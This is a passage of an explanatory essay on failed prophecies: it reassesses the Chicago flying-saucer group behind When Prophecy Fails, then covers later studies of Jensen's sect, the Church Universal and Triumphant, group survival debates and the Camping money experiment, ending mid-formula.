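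That day they called the newspapers themselves. They also announced that they would sing carols outside on Christmas Eve, in case the saucers were just late, and about 200 rowdy spectators came. The psychologists took this new effort to get publicity as their main evidence that failure had led to proselytizing. Eleven people had faced the failure together in Chicago. The psychologists counted five whose faith remained "firm, unshaken, and lasting" and two, both only lightly committed, who gave up their belief completely. Most of the East Lansing followers were students who had gone home for Christmas. They faced the failure more or less alone, and most lost some or all of their belief.

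### The five conditions

Festinger and his colleagues had expected something like this before they met Martin. From their reading about earlier movements, including the Millerites, they had worked out five conditions under which a failed prediction should make believers more fervent:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they behave.
2. For its sake they have taken important actions that are difficult to undo.
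3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believer recognises that they have.
5. The believer has the support of other believers.

Conviction and commitment make the belief hard to give up, while a clear refutation creates pressure to abandon it. The authors thought a person facing this pressure alone would usually yield, but a group could hold out together. Winning converts would ease the group's discomfort. If more and more people accept the belief, they wrote, "then clearly it must after all be correct."

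The second condition matters most for anyone making an irreversible choice. Charles Laughead met it when the university dismissed him shortly before December 21 for pressing his beliefs on student patients. A person who has skipped ten years of pension contributions also meets it, though less dramatically.

Having five conditions also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a defender can say that anyone who left the group lacked conviction, commitment or support from other believers. To rule this out, researchers have to establish who was committed before the predicted date arrives, without interfering with the group.

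### Recruiting before the flood date

The claim that the group proselytized more after December 21 depends on how much it had proselytized before. *When Prophecy Fails* describes two press releases in August and September, a few talks and not much else before that date. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, published the following year, Festinger called this a "brief spurt of activity".

Kelly found that the proselytising had gone on for most of 1954. In April and May, Martin's messages told her to look for followers and to "spread the news, tell the story". Later messages told Lillian Laughead to send copies to every saucer club in the country she could reach, and Charles Laughead to organise publicity. In May the saucer magazine *Roundhouse* printed an article by Charles about a message, almost certainly Martin's, that told its recipient to gather people as often as possible and tell them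 about the "Saucer People".

*When Prophecy Fails* says that Charles Laughead sent his August announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers, and that apparently none of them printed it or asked for more. In fact, *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. The announcement mentioned a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and the researchers' notes describe Laughead trying to recruit a possible publisher who had become a regular visitor.

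Martin was also trying to win over local teenagers and children, which annoyed the police and the parents' associations. She told observers that her job until the cataclysm was to gather in newcomers. Festinger and Schachter watched Laughead and others work on five visiting boys, who heard that only 144,000 people would be saved and that they were among them. The two psychologists' notes describe "real proselytizing, working, pounding," and "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". Readers of their book would not guess that they had written this about the days before the predicted flood.

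Kelly also compares how the book treats two visitors. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery plots. Martin told him that this was the least of her worries, and she and another believer then spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book includes this visit in its account of a period with little proselytizing. On December 18 an Air Force sergeant came, and Martin lectured him for an hour and a half. The book presents this visit as an example of how much energy the group was now devoting to converts.

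Some of Kelly's evidence is less damaging than it looks because of its date. On December 18 Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and notes from the next day describe Martin handing visitors over to "lieutenants" because there were too many for her. But by then two saucers had failed to come, and the book treats those failures as disappointments in their own right, so the theory would predict more recruiting on the 18th. Kelly objects that the authors moved the starting point to suit whatever they found, and the case of the cemetery salesman suggests that they did. The session with the five boys can be dated only to before the flood was due. The spring messages and the *Roundhouse* letters are much harder to explain away, since they came months before the phone call from "Captain Video".

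The change in how the group treated newspapers is the best evidence for the book's version. Kelly accepts that it happened but gives a more ordinary explanation. Before the predicted date, the believers were busy learning a password ("I left my hat at home") and preparing for a journey into space, and the reporters who rang were mostly making fun of them. Afterwards they had no journey to prepare for and wanted to give their side of the story. Either motive could have produced the calls to the press, but the effort was short. Marsh Ray, a paid observer who first visited on Christmas Day, found people waiting for a sign, with nobody in charge and no recruiting that he could see.

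### Brother Henry and the Christmas message

*When Prophecy Fails* admits that the researchers' presence must have had some effect, but says they tried to keep it small. That would have been difficult, because researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

Riecken had a much bigger role than the book suggests. Martin called him "Brother Henry", a title that Doris Bosted, one of the paid observers, had not heard her use for anyone else. At a meeting in November, everyone meditated until he arrived, and Martin then asked him whether he had a message for them. On December 3 she told him that he was a close friend of Sananda and that nobody was to contradict him. He told another medium in the group, whom the book calls Bertha, that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. He later wrote that he could probably have taken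 over the movement if he had had a message for it.

Kelly's claim that Martin called Riecken the favourite son of God is less certain, because it relies on a ChatGPT transcription of a note in faded handwriting. But the case for Riecken's standing doesn't depend on that note, and Kelly has put redacted copies of the documents online for others to check.

Other observers also made the prophecy seem more credible. Elizabeth Williams, who watched the East Lansing group, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood. When she saw how much this impressed people, she retold the story with more emphasis on the flood. She later faked automatic writing for one of the members. Martin heard about Williams and a second East Lansing observer, Frank Nall, and described their arrival in detail as a sign that people were mysteriously being drawn to the movement. Bosted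 and the psychologists noted that Martin accepted the pair as "independent confirmation of the whole business".

On the night itself, Riecken pressed the believers to admit the prophecy had failed. When Martin offered a message meant to rescue the prophecy, Riecken called the message "pretty dense all right" and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Inside, Martin wept, begged the group to stay together and warned of black beasts that were breathing germs into people. Outside, Riecken told Laughead he was struggling to believe and asked for his help.

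Laughead replied that he had struggled too in recent months. What he said next has become the best-known statement of how commitment affects belief. He said he had given up "just about everything" and burned every bridge. He told them, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." He said he would not doubt even if they had to tell the press the next day that they had been wrong.

Riecken thanked him for saying just what he had been looking for, then went back in, visibly ecstatic, and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the Christmas message.

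Laughead was speaking to Riecken, a younger man of supposedly high spiritual rank who had just begged him for reassurance. People who are trying to reassure someone often sound more certain than they are. So although the speech sounds like a first-hand description of dissonance, it is poor evidence of how firmly Laughead would have believed if nobody had asked. It is still good evidence that he connected his sacrifices with his belief, because Riecken had not told him to bring up everything he had given up.

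Kelly goes too far in saying that Riecken drove Martin's despair, Laughead's speech and the Christmas message. Martin had already tried one explanation before Riecken walked out, so she did not need his encouragement to look for a way to save the prophecy. Kelly also writes in the abstract that Riecken admitted he "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the passage Kelly quotes, Riecken wrote only that he had precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house. Martin might well have written something like the Christmas message anyway. Nobody can now tell, because one of the people studying her reaction had first mocked her explanation and then restored her confidence.

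The researchers went on interfering after the predicted date. Riecken told the believers that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to check their accounts against what the Space Brothers already knew. This got him his final interviews and access to a box of Martin's sealed prophecies, which he bound with a "Seal of Protection" and entrusted to Don Salzman, another paid observer. According to the book, a believer called Mark had the box and would not break the seal even to get back his own papers. The authors used this as an example of faith surviving the failure. Kelly thinks they made the story up. It is hard to see how it could be true unless Salzman later passed the box to Mark.

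### What became of the believers

By the end of December the group was scattering. Police were threatening arrests, and Martin hid in another suburb before leaving the Midwest. The Laugheads faced a court inquiry into Charles's sanity. The observers also contributed to this. Before the flood date, Charles's sister had asked for someone to check on the couple's children, and Williams, who was helping to look after them, told the visiting psychologist to stop her investigation. University officials who knew about the study then made her drop the investigation. After the flood date, Nall took the Laugheads' son for a drive, partly to give a court officer time to reach the house before the boy could take his younger sister to Chicago.

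The authors blamed outside pressure for the group's breakup, and suggested that with more skilful recruiting the prophecy's failure might have been the movement's beginning. Kelly blames the failure itself. The disappointment and the legal trouble came within days of each other, so the breakup doesn't show which mattered more. Saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months anyway. But the authors had claimed that the committed believers' faith was lasting, and they had very little time to observe whether it was. A blogger for Discover had noticed this from the book alone, before Kelly's paper. The blogger thought Martin seemed genuinely unfazed, but found little evidence that the others, even the most committed, kept believing for more than a few days.

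Kelly says that Martin recanted. In 1955 she told Gray Barker, editor of a saucer magazine, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". The Debrief considers this more nuanced than an admission of error. It looks a lot like Hiram Edson's reinterpretation of the Great Disappointment, since believers had taken the zips out of their clothes to board a saucer and had plainly expected it to pick them up physically.

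Martin's later teaching is better evidence for Kelly, because she left the failed prophecy out of it. Under the name Sister Thedra she went on channelling messages until her death in 1992, and her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes. None of them contains a defence of the flood prophecy or the Christmas message. Within about two years of the failed date she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her new audience believed in her powers and would probably have accepted the old story, but she did not tell it. The record for the Laugheads is thinner. Kelly found no formal recantation from either of them, but also no sign that they tried to spread the prophecy again.

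Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused rather narrowly on proselytizing and could have said more about how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, this time on the word of a different medium. They and Martin later studied alien messages in Latin America with an occult writer. Kelly had already addressed this objection in the paper. Festinger and his colleagues did not expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, Kelly argued, so by the same standard they could not count a general belief in aliens as faith in Martin's prophecy.

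That is a fair test of the book's claim, but the general belief matters more to somebody deciding what to do about the next predicted date. The Laugheads accepted that the December 21 prediction was wrong but kept trusting psychic messages, the method that had produced it, and less than six months later they were waiting for another saucer.

### Deliberate deception and the 2026 reply

Festinger also described the group differently in his two books. *When Prophecy Fails* reported that 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, but that only eight were heavily committed and 18 could "hardly be called members". It also reported that several people in Chicago drifted away as successive deadlines passed. A year later, *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages and whose conviction did not seem to waver after the prophecy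 failed. Both books had been in libraries for nearly 70 years, so readers could have noticed this discrepancy without the archives.

Kelly concludes that the authors misled their readers on purpose. They did leave out things they had written down themselves, such as the hard sell to the five boys and the full extent of Riecken's authority, and the story of the box looks worse than an omission. According to Lyman in The Spectator, the believers also appear in the files as "idiots" and "pigs", which suggests little care to be fair to them. But hiding their own interference does not show that the authors knew their theory had failed. Riecken took Laughead's speech as confirmation of the theory, even though Riecken himself had asked for the speech. The authors may have sincerely believed that they had seen what they predicted, and left out evidence to make it as clear to readers as it was to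 them.

Psychologists who study dissonance have defended the theory more than the book. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones did so in a March 2026 Psychology Today post, available online as QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), in response to a New Yorker article that asked whether cognitive dissonance is real. They described the 1954 research as highly subjective and of a kind psychologists now rarely do, and said the theory rests on thousands of later experiments. They also said the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a prophecy fails, or that it stays stronger forever, and they pointed to the five conditions.

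The Harmon-Joneses are right that the theory does not depend on Dorothy Martin, and Gulyas also thinks that Kelly overestimates the damage to it. But in defending it, they give up most of what made the book famous. Festinger and his colleagues used the book to help explain movements that lasted for years or centuries, not just how people feel for a few days after a disappointment, and they wrote that the leading believers' faith was lasting. The Harmon-Joneses also repeat that the group's members intensified their beliefs, without discussing the notes that put this in doubt. The Chicago group may confirm the theory if a burst of conviction that is over by New Year is enough, but then the theory predicts very little about what believers will do with the rest of their lives.

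### What the case can still teach

The Chicago group can no longer serve as evidence that a failed prediction makes believers recruit harder, or that their groups usually survive it. The comparison between committed and uncommitted members is not much better evidence, because it rests on eleven people in Chicago, and the researchers had spent weeks encouraging some of them to believe. Commitment may well make a belief harder to drop, as Laughead said it did for him, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, including field studies of other groups and laboratory experiments.

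The observers unintentionally showed how easily a small group can mistake the presence of other believers for evidence that it is right. Martin thought that strangers were arriving independently, each with their own reason to believe, but several of them worked for the same three psychologists. Friends who rely on each other's word can make the same mistake without any deception.

The case also shows that the harm from acting on a prophecy does not depend on how long the belief lasts. Charles Laughead had lost his job before the flood was due. Soon afterwards, a court took custody of his youngest daughter while he faced an accusation of insanity, and by early 1955 the family had sold their house in Michigan.

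## Later field studies and reviews of groups whose date passed

The psychologists who watched Dorothy Martin's group had made a claim that others could test by finding a committed group whose date was about to pass and seeing whether its members started recruiting when it did. Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden made an early attempt in *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), which describes a Pentecostal congregation that went underground to survive a nuclear war.

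The congregation's prophet, whom Hardyck and Braden called Mrs Shepard, sometimes spoke messages that members wrote down and believed came from God. The messages seemed to warn of an imminent attack. Members built shelters 50 miles from a city they expected a bomb to hit, connected them by intercom and stocked them with food. About 135 people went in on July 4. When Mrs Shepard told them to come out 42 days later, 103 were still there.

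They met in their church a few hours afterwards. Melton writes that when Mrs Shepard asked if they had had victory, they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" Members testified that the weeks underground had strengthened their faith. They still thought a war was coming, but they reread the written messages and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a world that had fallen asleep.

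The group made no effort to convert anyone, although it had ample opportunity. Reporters had followed the story since the group built its shelters, and the leaders gave a news conference when they came out. Members also seemed willing to preach, since they had expected to lead a worldwide evangelism campaign among the survivors of the war.

Hardyck and Braden suggested that believers recruit when outsiders mock them and when their own group gives them too little support. This congregation was close-knit, and the public had mostly left it alone. Hardyck and Braden may be right, but they thought of these two conditions after they knew the result, and added them to a theory that already had five conditions.

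The congregation is weaker evidence that belief survives a failed prediction. Its messages, unlike the prediction of a flood on December 21, were vague enough for members to decide that they had misread them. Also, 32 people, nearly a quarter of the group, had come up early, and their later beliefs would be the most useful to know.

### Leland Jensen and April 29, 1980

Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins studied a small sect in Missoula, Montana, and spent the predicted night in fallout shelters with the believers, so *When The Bombs Drop* (1983) could describe it firsthand. Unlike the researchers in Chicago, they had the leader's permission.

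The leader, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor. The Baha'i Faith had expelled him in 1960 for backing a rival claimant to its leadership, and it disowns his sect. In 1969 a court convicted him of a sexual offence against a 15-year-old patient. In prison he came to believe that he was a high priest foretold in the Book of Zechariah, and from 1971 he taught that a nuclear war would begin in 1980. In 1979 he predicted that the war would start at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity within an hour.

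About 150 people in Montana, Wyoming, Colorado and Arkansas planned to take shelter. Many had moved to Missoula to be near Jensen, some from almost 2,000 miles away. They built shelters at great expense and often ran up bills they later had trouble paying. Most were in their twenties and did jobs such as thinning trees, driving buses or repairing cars. Hardly any owned a home, so they had less to lose than the Jehovah's Witnesses who sold their houses, but also less to fall back on. Jensen had written that a religion which could not name the day and the hour lacked divine guidance, so he could not back away from his date without discrediting his own religion.

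On April 28 about 80 people shared a cheerful meal. The next afternoon, members in the community shelter, which was for those who could not afford their own, kept busy with last-minute jobs. They grew quieter as 5:55 approached, and nobody commented when it passed. The door was not yet securely in place, and many people slipped out. At about 8:30 a large group, including Balch, went to a nearby restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Back underground they read or watched television. At 12:15 a.m. the shelter manager casually asked a few of them what they made of it, but they had little to say. By then about two-thirds of the people who had been there before 5:55 had left.

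In Chicago, Henry Riecken had demanded that the believers face the failure, and they answered with speeches about faith. Balch seems to have kept as quiet as everyone else at dinner in Missoula. That silence may be closer to what people do when nobody is pressing them for an explanation.

Jensen moved the war to 6:11 a.m. on May 7. By May 4 he had printed a four-page addendum to his latest book, in red, arguing that Noah had got the date of the flood wrong at first too. He also cited a caller's claim that the Soviet Union had launched a satellite armed with nuclear warheads at the predicted minute. His followers liked the comparison with Noah but mostly doubted the satellite. Few prepared for May 7. Jensen then suggested May 22 or 23, and the researchers knew of nobody who believed him. He later told them he had been "grasping at straws".

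Before April 29 the sect had devoted itself to recruiting, with a public-speaking club and a manual for teachers. On May 16, at the first gathering since the failed date, Jensen urged the 36 people present to teach as they never had before. He had brought a box of his books for them to hand out, but nobody took any. The sect did hardly any recruiting that summer.

Attendance fell from about 80 the night before the predicted war to 11 on September 27. This drop exaggerates the loss of belief, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen and never came back. Other people were exhausted or had moved away, often to escape the quarrels and gossip that followed the failure. Six months after the date, Balch and colleagues counted only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen, though three had been central figures. Outside Montana the sect almost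 disappeared. Everyone in the Arkansas group left, and perhaps three believers remained in Colorado and two in Wyoming. These numbers are approximate because the researchers had only eight interviews from those states.

Balch and colleagues found that what members recalled about their own reactions often did not match what the researchers had seen. Some who had presented themselves as true believers in April insisted in May that they had always been sceptical, and others took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. This is the study's most useful finding for judging other studies, and it is why Balch and colleagues doubted Hardyck and Braden's interviews. The same doubt applies to almost everything historians know about how ordinary believers felt.

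### Twenty dates by 1995

Researchers from the University of Montana kept visiting Jensen's sect as it made further predictions. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty predicted dates between 1980 and 1995.

In 1985 Jensen announced that Halley's comet would go into orbit around the earth on April 29, 1986, start to break up, and crash a year later. His followers talked eagerly about comets for months but made almost no preparations. Jensen told them that Missoula was remote enough to be safe, and that if necessary they could stock the tunnels under the city in three days. They met for a meal the night before the comet was due, and nobody mentioned it. The morning after the prediction failed, they went to work as usual.

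Neal Chase, Jensen's chief interpreter of scripture, made all eighteen predictions in the 1990s, with Jensen's approval. He predicted smaller disasters that would lead up to the great war, most often the destruction of New York by a terrorist's nuclear bomb. He still named exact days, but was much vaguer about what would count as being right. One of his dates for New York was in late November 1992. Three months later, terrorists set off a conventional bomb under the World Trade Center. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about "a season and a time", decided that a season meant three months, and declared that he had been right to the second. He then announced a "fiery holocaust" in New York for March 23, 1994. A gas pipeline exploded that night in Edison, New Jersey, and he treated it as a warning from God. By October 1994 he was claiming a "100 percent track record". Anyone who names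 enough dates and accepts any explosion in the region within a few months will eventually be able to claim a success.

Chase also began to make excuses before his dates arrived. Before one date, he said he didn't care whether the bombing came that day, the next day or the next year. Ordinary members had been doing this since 1986, when some suggested that God was using the comet to test them, or to distract the world from an asteroid. Balch and colleagues call such excuses "disclaimers", and people who had made them had little to explain when a date failed.

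The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they gave interviews, urged members to recruit and sent out press releases, some to the Vatican and the United Nations. Their followers did not share this enthusiasm. The leaders had publicly staked their reputations on each date, which may be why they felt a greater need to defend it.

Jensen's followers stopped making sacrifices for the predictions long before they stopped believing in him. In 1980 they moved house and went into debt. In the 1990s a few newer members stored survival gear, and twice, when a predicted earthquake was due, some people packed their belongings and camped in parks or back yards. Those who had lived through the failed predictions of the 1980s took the new dates least seriously. They may have learned from experience, or the people who took dates most seriously may already have left.

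The sect meanwhile turned to other activities. Though it probably had fewer than 100 members in the whole country, it set up a governing council and several local ones, which elected officers and passed laws for members' conduct. People left faster in the 1990s than before, but mainly because of disputes over doctrine and the council's interference in their private lives. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still put much emphasis on the predictions. He admitted to "feeling stupid" when they failed, and said he would leave if the nuclear war had not happened by 2000. Unfortunately, few believers in any of these studies said in advance what would change their minds.

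### The Church Universal and Triumphant in 1990

The Church Universal and Triumphant was far larger and richer than Jensen's sect. Its leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, taught that "ascended masters" such as Jesus and the Buddha spoke through her. In 1986 she moved the headquarters to a Montana ranch beside Yellowstone National Park and began to warn of nuclear war. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church Universal & Triumphant / Summit Lighthouse Timeline* records that in October 1987 she gave followers 24 months to prepare. In late 1989 she declared March and April 1990 a period of danger.

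Thousands of followers came to Montana. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they had dug 45 shelters, the largest for 756 people, and that about 2,500 members were supposed to stay underground for seven months to seven years. Prophet's daughter Erin estimated that the main shelter and many smaller ones cost $20 million, according to CBS News. That would be about $8,000 for each of the 2,500 members. Literary Hub's *Whoever Said Nuclear Armageddon Was Easy?* gives $25 million for the church's own bunkers alone, so the total may have been higher.

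Some members sold their homes, quit their jobs and maxed out their credit cards, according to High Country News (1999). On March 15, 1990, thousands of people spent the night in the shelters. The next morning some of them came out carrying Geiger counters to check whether the bombs had fallen, while cars went by on the highway. Church officials said that day that it had been a drill, according to a local newspaper report in the Cult Education Institute's *The Legacy of Elizabeth Clare Prophet*.

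Creditors soon wanted their money for the dried beans, plywood and cement. Contractors put liens on the shelters, and one member went to jail for refusing to pay workers from outside the church. Erin Prophet, a former leader of the church, writes in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, that about a third of the members left. She estimates that formal membership peaked at between 5,000 and 10,000, so about 1,700 to 3,300 people may have left. Some may have left for other reasons. In April the main shelter's tanks leaked 31,000 gallons of fuel, which cost nearly $1 million to clean up, and the church was also facing lawsuits and the aftermath of an illegal purchase of guns.

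Elizabeth Prophet never admitted that a prophecy had failed. She had not said war was certain, and she had always taught that prayer could prevent it, so members who had prayed for hours a day could believe they had saved the world. She also said the danger would last for twelve years. Her daughter describes this as an update made after the original danger period had ended. But High Country News quotes a warning from February 1990 that worse calamities would come on April 23 "and following", and it links that day to the start of the twelve years. If the February date is right, Prophet already had this explanation before anyone spent a night underground.

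Her prophecy came closest of these to a forecast with a probability attached, but this did little to protect her followers. The church's leaders were selling its centres in major cities and warning people without shelters to leave Montana, which suggested that they thought disaster was more likely than not. Members who sold their houses in response were as badly off on March 16 as if she had told them war was certain.

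### Why some groups cope better than others

After the 1980 failure, Balch and colleagues tried to explain why Jensen's followers had been so demoralised although the other two groups had proclaimed victory. They thought it mattered whether believers were together when the date passed and how soon the leader explained the failure. Martin's followers were in one house and received a new message before dawn. Mrs Shepard's were in several shelters, but each had a strong leader and an intercom. Jensen had made no plans to keep in touch with his followers, who heard his explanations by word of mouth over the following weeks.

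The researchers also thought that sharing an identity beyond the prediction helped people stay. Jensen's followers still had more than a century of Baha'i teachings, and that summer they began to say they had neglected those teachings in their excitement about the war. Martin's followers had little in common except their belief in the flood. The table adds Jensen's followers in other states and the Church Universal and Triumphant to the comparison.

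| Group | Together when the date passed? | Leader's explanation | Shared beliefs beyond the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's followers in Chicago, 1954 | Yes | Within hours | Weak | Scattered within weeks |
| Mrs Shepard's congregation | Yes, by intercom | By the day they came out | Strong | Belief apparently held |
| Jensen's followers in Missoula, 1980 | Partly | Slow and changing | Strong | Demoralised, but few rejected Jensen |
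| Jensen's followers in other states, 1980 | In small, distant groups | Slow and changing | Less clear | Nearly all left |
| Church Universal and Triumphant, 1990 | Mostly | The next day | Strong | About a third left |

A group's wider beliefs seem to matter most for whether it lasts. Martin's followers had each other's company and a quick explanation for the failure, but these kept them together for only a few days. Balch and colleagues could not have known this in 1983 because they had to rely on *When Prophecy Fails*. Most of Jensen's followers in Missoula kept their faith in him even though he handled the failure badly.

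But wider beliefs can also make it easier to leave. Jensen had founded his Colorado and Arkansas groups in 1978 while trying to convert people who already belonged to another Baha'i splinter group. They could drop Jensen and still be Baha'is. This may partly explain why they left so readily, though their distance from him probably mattered too.

The Church Universal and Triumphant fits the explanation less well. It had thousands of people underground together, an official account by the next day and an elaborate theology, yet it lost about a third of its members. It might have lost more without these advantages, but nobody can check. Balch and colleagues also proposed that believers who have to explain themselves in public will profess stronger faith and try harder to persuade others. Mrs Shepard's congregation faced the press and professed strong faith, but did not recruit. The researchers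 called their conclusions tentative, which was reasonable because they had inferred three causes from three groups.

If this account of quick explanations is right, the leader who best holds a group together may also do the most to stop its members from noticing a mistake. Jensen's slowness to explain made his followers miserable, but it gave them weeks to think for themselves. When he proposed May 7 as a new date, hardly anyone spent more money on it.

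### Whether groups usually survive

*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), a review of this research, criticizes scholars for reducing Festinger's book to the claim that believers recruit harder after a prophecy fails. Later field studies give that claim little support. Reviewers long thought Festinger was broadly right on the separate question of whether groups survive at all.

Melton wrote in 1985 that prophecy "seldom fails" within religious groups, and that times of testing tend to make the groups stronger. In Melton's view, outsiders notice only the prediction, but members also have friends, rituals and an account of the universe, much of which no event could refute. After a failure, members rely on these relationships, practices and beliefs, and reinterpret the prediction.

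One of Melton's main examples is the Universal Link, a network of mediums that began in England and expected a spectacular event, involving nuclear energy in some way, by Christmas 1967. When nothing happened, Nellie Cain, a member in Michigan, wrote that people had taken the message too literally. A year later she reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy. Melton's evidence is what a few prominent members wrote or said within about a year of the date. It shows that committed people can explain a failed prophecy, but not how many others accepted the explanation.

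The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the field in 1999. Dawson thought Festinger had overemphasized proselytizing and warned against relying on a Chicago group with so many researchers in it, but still concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups usually collapse after a failed prophecy, and that survivorship bias has hidden this. Scholars often study a failed prophecy years later, when the groups that collapsed have no members left to interview and few surviving documents. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups name a date and 80 of them collapse within a year. If scholars write about half of the 20 that last but only one in 20 of those that collapse, they will publish ten cases of survival and four of collapse. Anyone who reads all fourteen will conclude that about 70% of groups survive, when the true figure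 is 20%.

Kelly also reexamined the cases that earlier reviewers had counted as survivals. Of five that Melton cited, Kelly found that two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Dawson had listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although it was defunct according to Dawson's own source. Both reviewers had also counted Martin's group, which broke up within weeks. These serious errors leave very little support for the idea that failure usually strengthens a group. Melton also cited the first study of Jensen's followers, which found them confused and quarrelling, but only to show that they had not recruited.

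Kelly has a good answer to the objection that the published cases are a poor sample. If the sample favours survivors and collapse is still the most common outcome in it, the real rate of collapse is probably higher. It is harder to show that the failed prophecy caused these groups to collapse, because small, new religious groups often fall apart anyway, as the flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s did. To measure the effect of a failed date, researchers would need to compare groups that named one with similar groups that did not, choosing both before the date arrived. Researchers have studied very few groups that way. They were already watching Martin's and Jensen's groups before the date, and one collapsed while the other shrank and carried on.

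Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failure if they take their prophecies from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's visions or psychic powers. This seems plausible, because someone who has misread the Bible can blame their interpretation and still trust the Bible. Chase said that he and Jensen could not be false prophets, since they only interpreted what was already there. A medium whose message fails has no such excuse. The Adventists, the Jehovah's Witnesses and Martin's group fit this pattern, but the Church Universal and Triumphant lasted for decades while relying on messages from ascended masters.

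### What counts as survival

Some of the disagreement is about what it means for a group to survive. Melton counts a group as surviving if an organisation carries on with a reinterpreted prophecy, even if individual members leave. The Millerites survived by that standard, through the Seventh-day Adventists, but not if survival means that most of the people who waited on October 22, 1844 stayed with the movement.

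Jensen's sect could count as having survived or collapsed, depending on what a researcher measures and when. It still had a name, a leader and regular meetings in 1995. Balch and colleagues counted as defectors only those who no longer believed that Jensen was the promised figure from Zechariah, and they found just four in Missoula. If they had asked who still expected the bombs to drop on a date that Jensen named, they would have found almost nobody by late May 1980. The sect seemed to be dying in September 1980, but by 1982 members had started recruiting again, and the newcomers were keener than those who had been through the failure.

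The Church Universal and Triumphant changed in the opposite direction. Its summer conference in 1992, two years after the night in the shelters, drew 5,000 people, more than any before it. But donations had fallen, and Prophet developed Alzheimer's disease and retired in 2000, after which the church split and dwindled. A scholar who stopped studying the church in 1992 would have called it a clear case of survival. Prophet's illness explains the decline better than a prophecy ten years earlier, though the debts and departures of 1990 cannot have helped.

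Whether an organisation survives is not much help to someone deciding whether to sell a house, because a church can outlast a failed date while former members are still paying for their shelters. A group can also end because members want back what they gave. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God made a series of failed prophecies during the 1990s. People left, and some demanded their donations back. John Walliss, a sociologist of religion, thinks the evidence, though patchy, suggests that the leaders could not or would not repay them and began to kill their opponents. In March 2000 hundreds of the remaining members died in a fire at their church.

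## Experiments: a money test of belief and laboratory tests of dissonance

Before Leland Jensen's predicted date passed, nobody measured how strongly his followers believed in it, so it is hard to tell whether those who later claimed to have been sceptical all along really had been. Asking them at the time might not have helped, because people often profess more faith in front of friends than they actually have.

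In 2011 the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping a choice between a small sum of money before his predicted end of the world and a much larger sum after it. *The Economics of Faith* (2012) reports the results.

### Harold Camping's prediction

Camping ran Family Radio, one of the largest Christian networks in the United States, and had been answering listeners' questions about the Bible on air for nearly fifty years. He taught that on May 21, 2011, God would carry the saved up to heaven, an event many Protestants call the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer on a ruined earth until October 21, when God would destroy it.

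Camping's arithmetic resembled that of William Miller, who had read each day in a prophecy as a year. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and read God's seven days' warning to Noah as 7,000 years, which put the end in 2011. He had earlier published a book about a possible 1994 date, without claiming to be sure of it, but this time he said there was "no longer any question". Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

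The prediction suited the economists because it implied that money would be worthless to everyone after May 21. Many followers were unsure whether they would be saved, but a cheque would be useless to them whether they were in heaven or left behind in the ruins.

### Five dollars now or up to $500 in four weeks

On two Sundays in May 2011, the economists set up a table outside the hall in Alameda, California, where Camping led a Bible study. They showed each volunteer a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. The volunteer circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day, or ticked a box if they preferred the $5 to all of them. A coin toss then decided whether the choice counted. If it did, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. Volunteers who had circled the amount on the ball received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others received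 a $5 cheque they could cash at once.

This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose someone would prefer $50 in four weeks to $5 today but circles only amounts of $100 or more. If the researcher draws the $50 ball, they get $5 instead of the $50 they would have preferred. They gain nothing by exaggerating, because their answer doesn't affect which ball the researcher draws.

Followers might also have refused the later money because they were impatient, confused by the balls or doubtful that strangers would pay. The economists therefore made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists still expect Christ to return soon but believe nobody can know the date. On average, those surveyed saw about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime, but very few expected it on May 21.

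The economists surveyed 27 people at Camping's Bible study and dropped four, two because they had discussed the experiment with each other and two because they turned out not to be followers. That left 23 followers to compare with 29 Adventists. The median Adventist would wait four weeks for $7. One follower would wait for $200. The other 22 would not wait for any sum below $500, and nearly all of them turned down $500 as well.

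### What the refusals imply about belief

Augenblick and colleagues turned these choices into probabilities with a short formula. A person who is indifferent between $5 now and a larger sum later satisfies

5 = δpv

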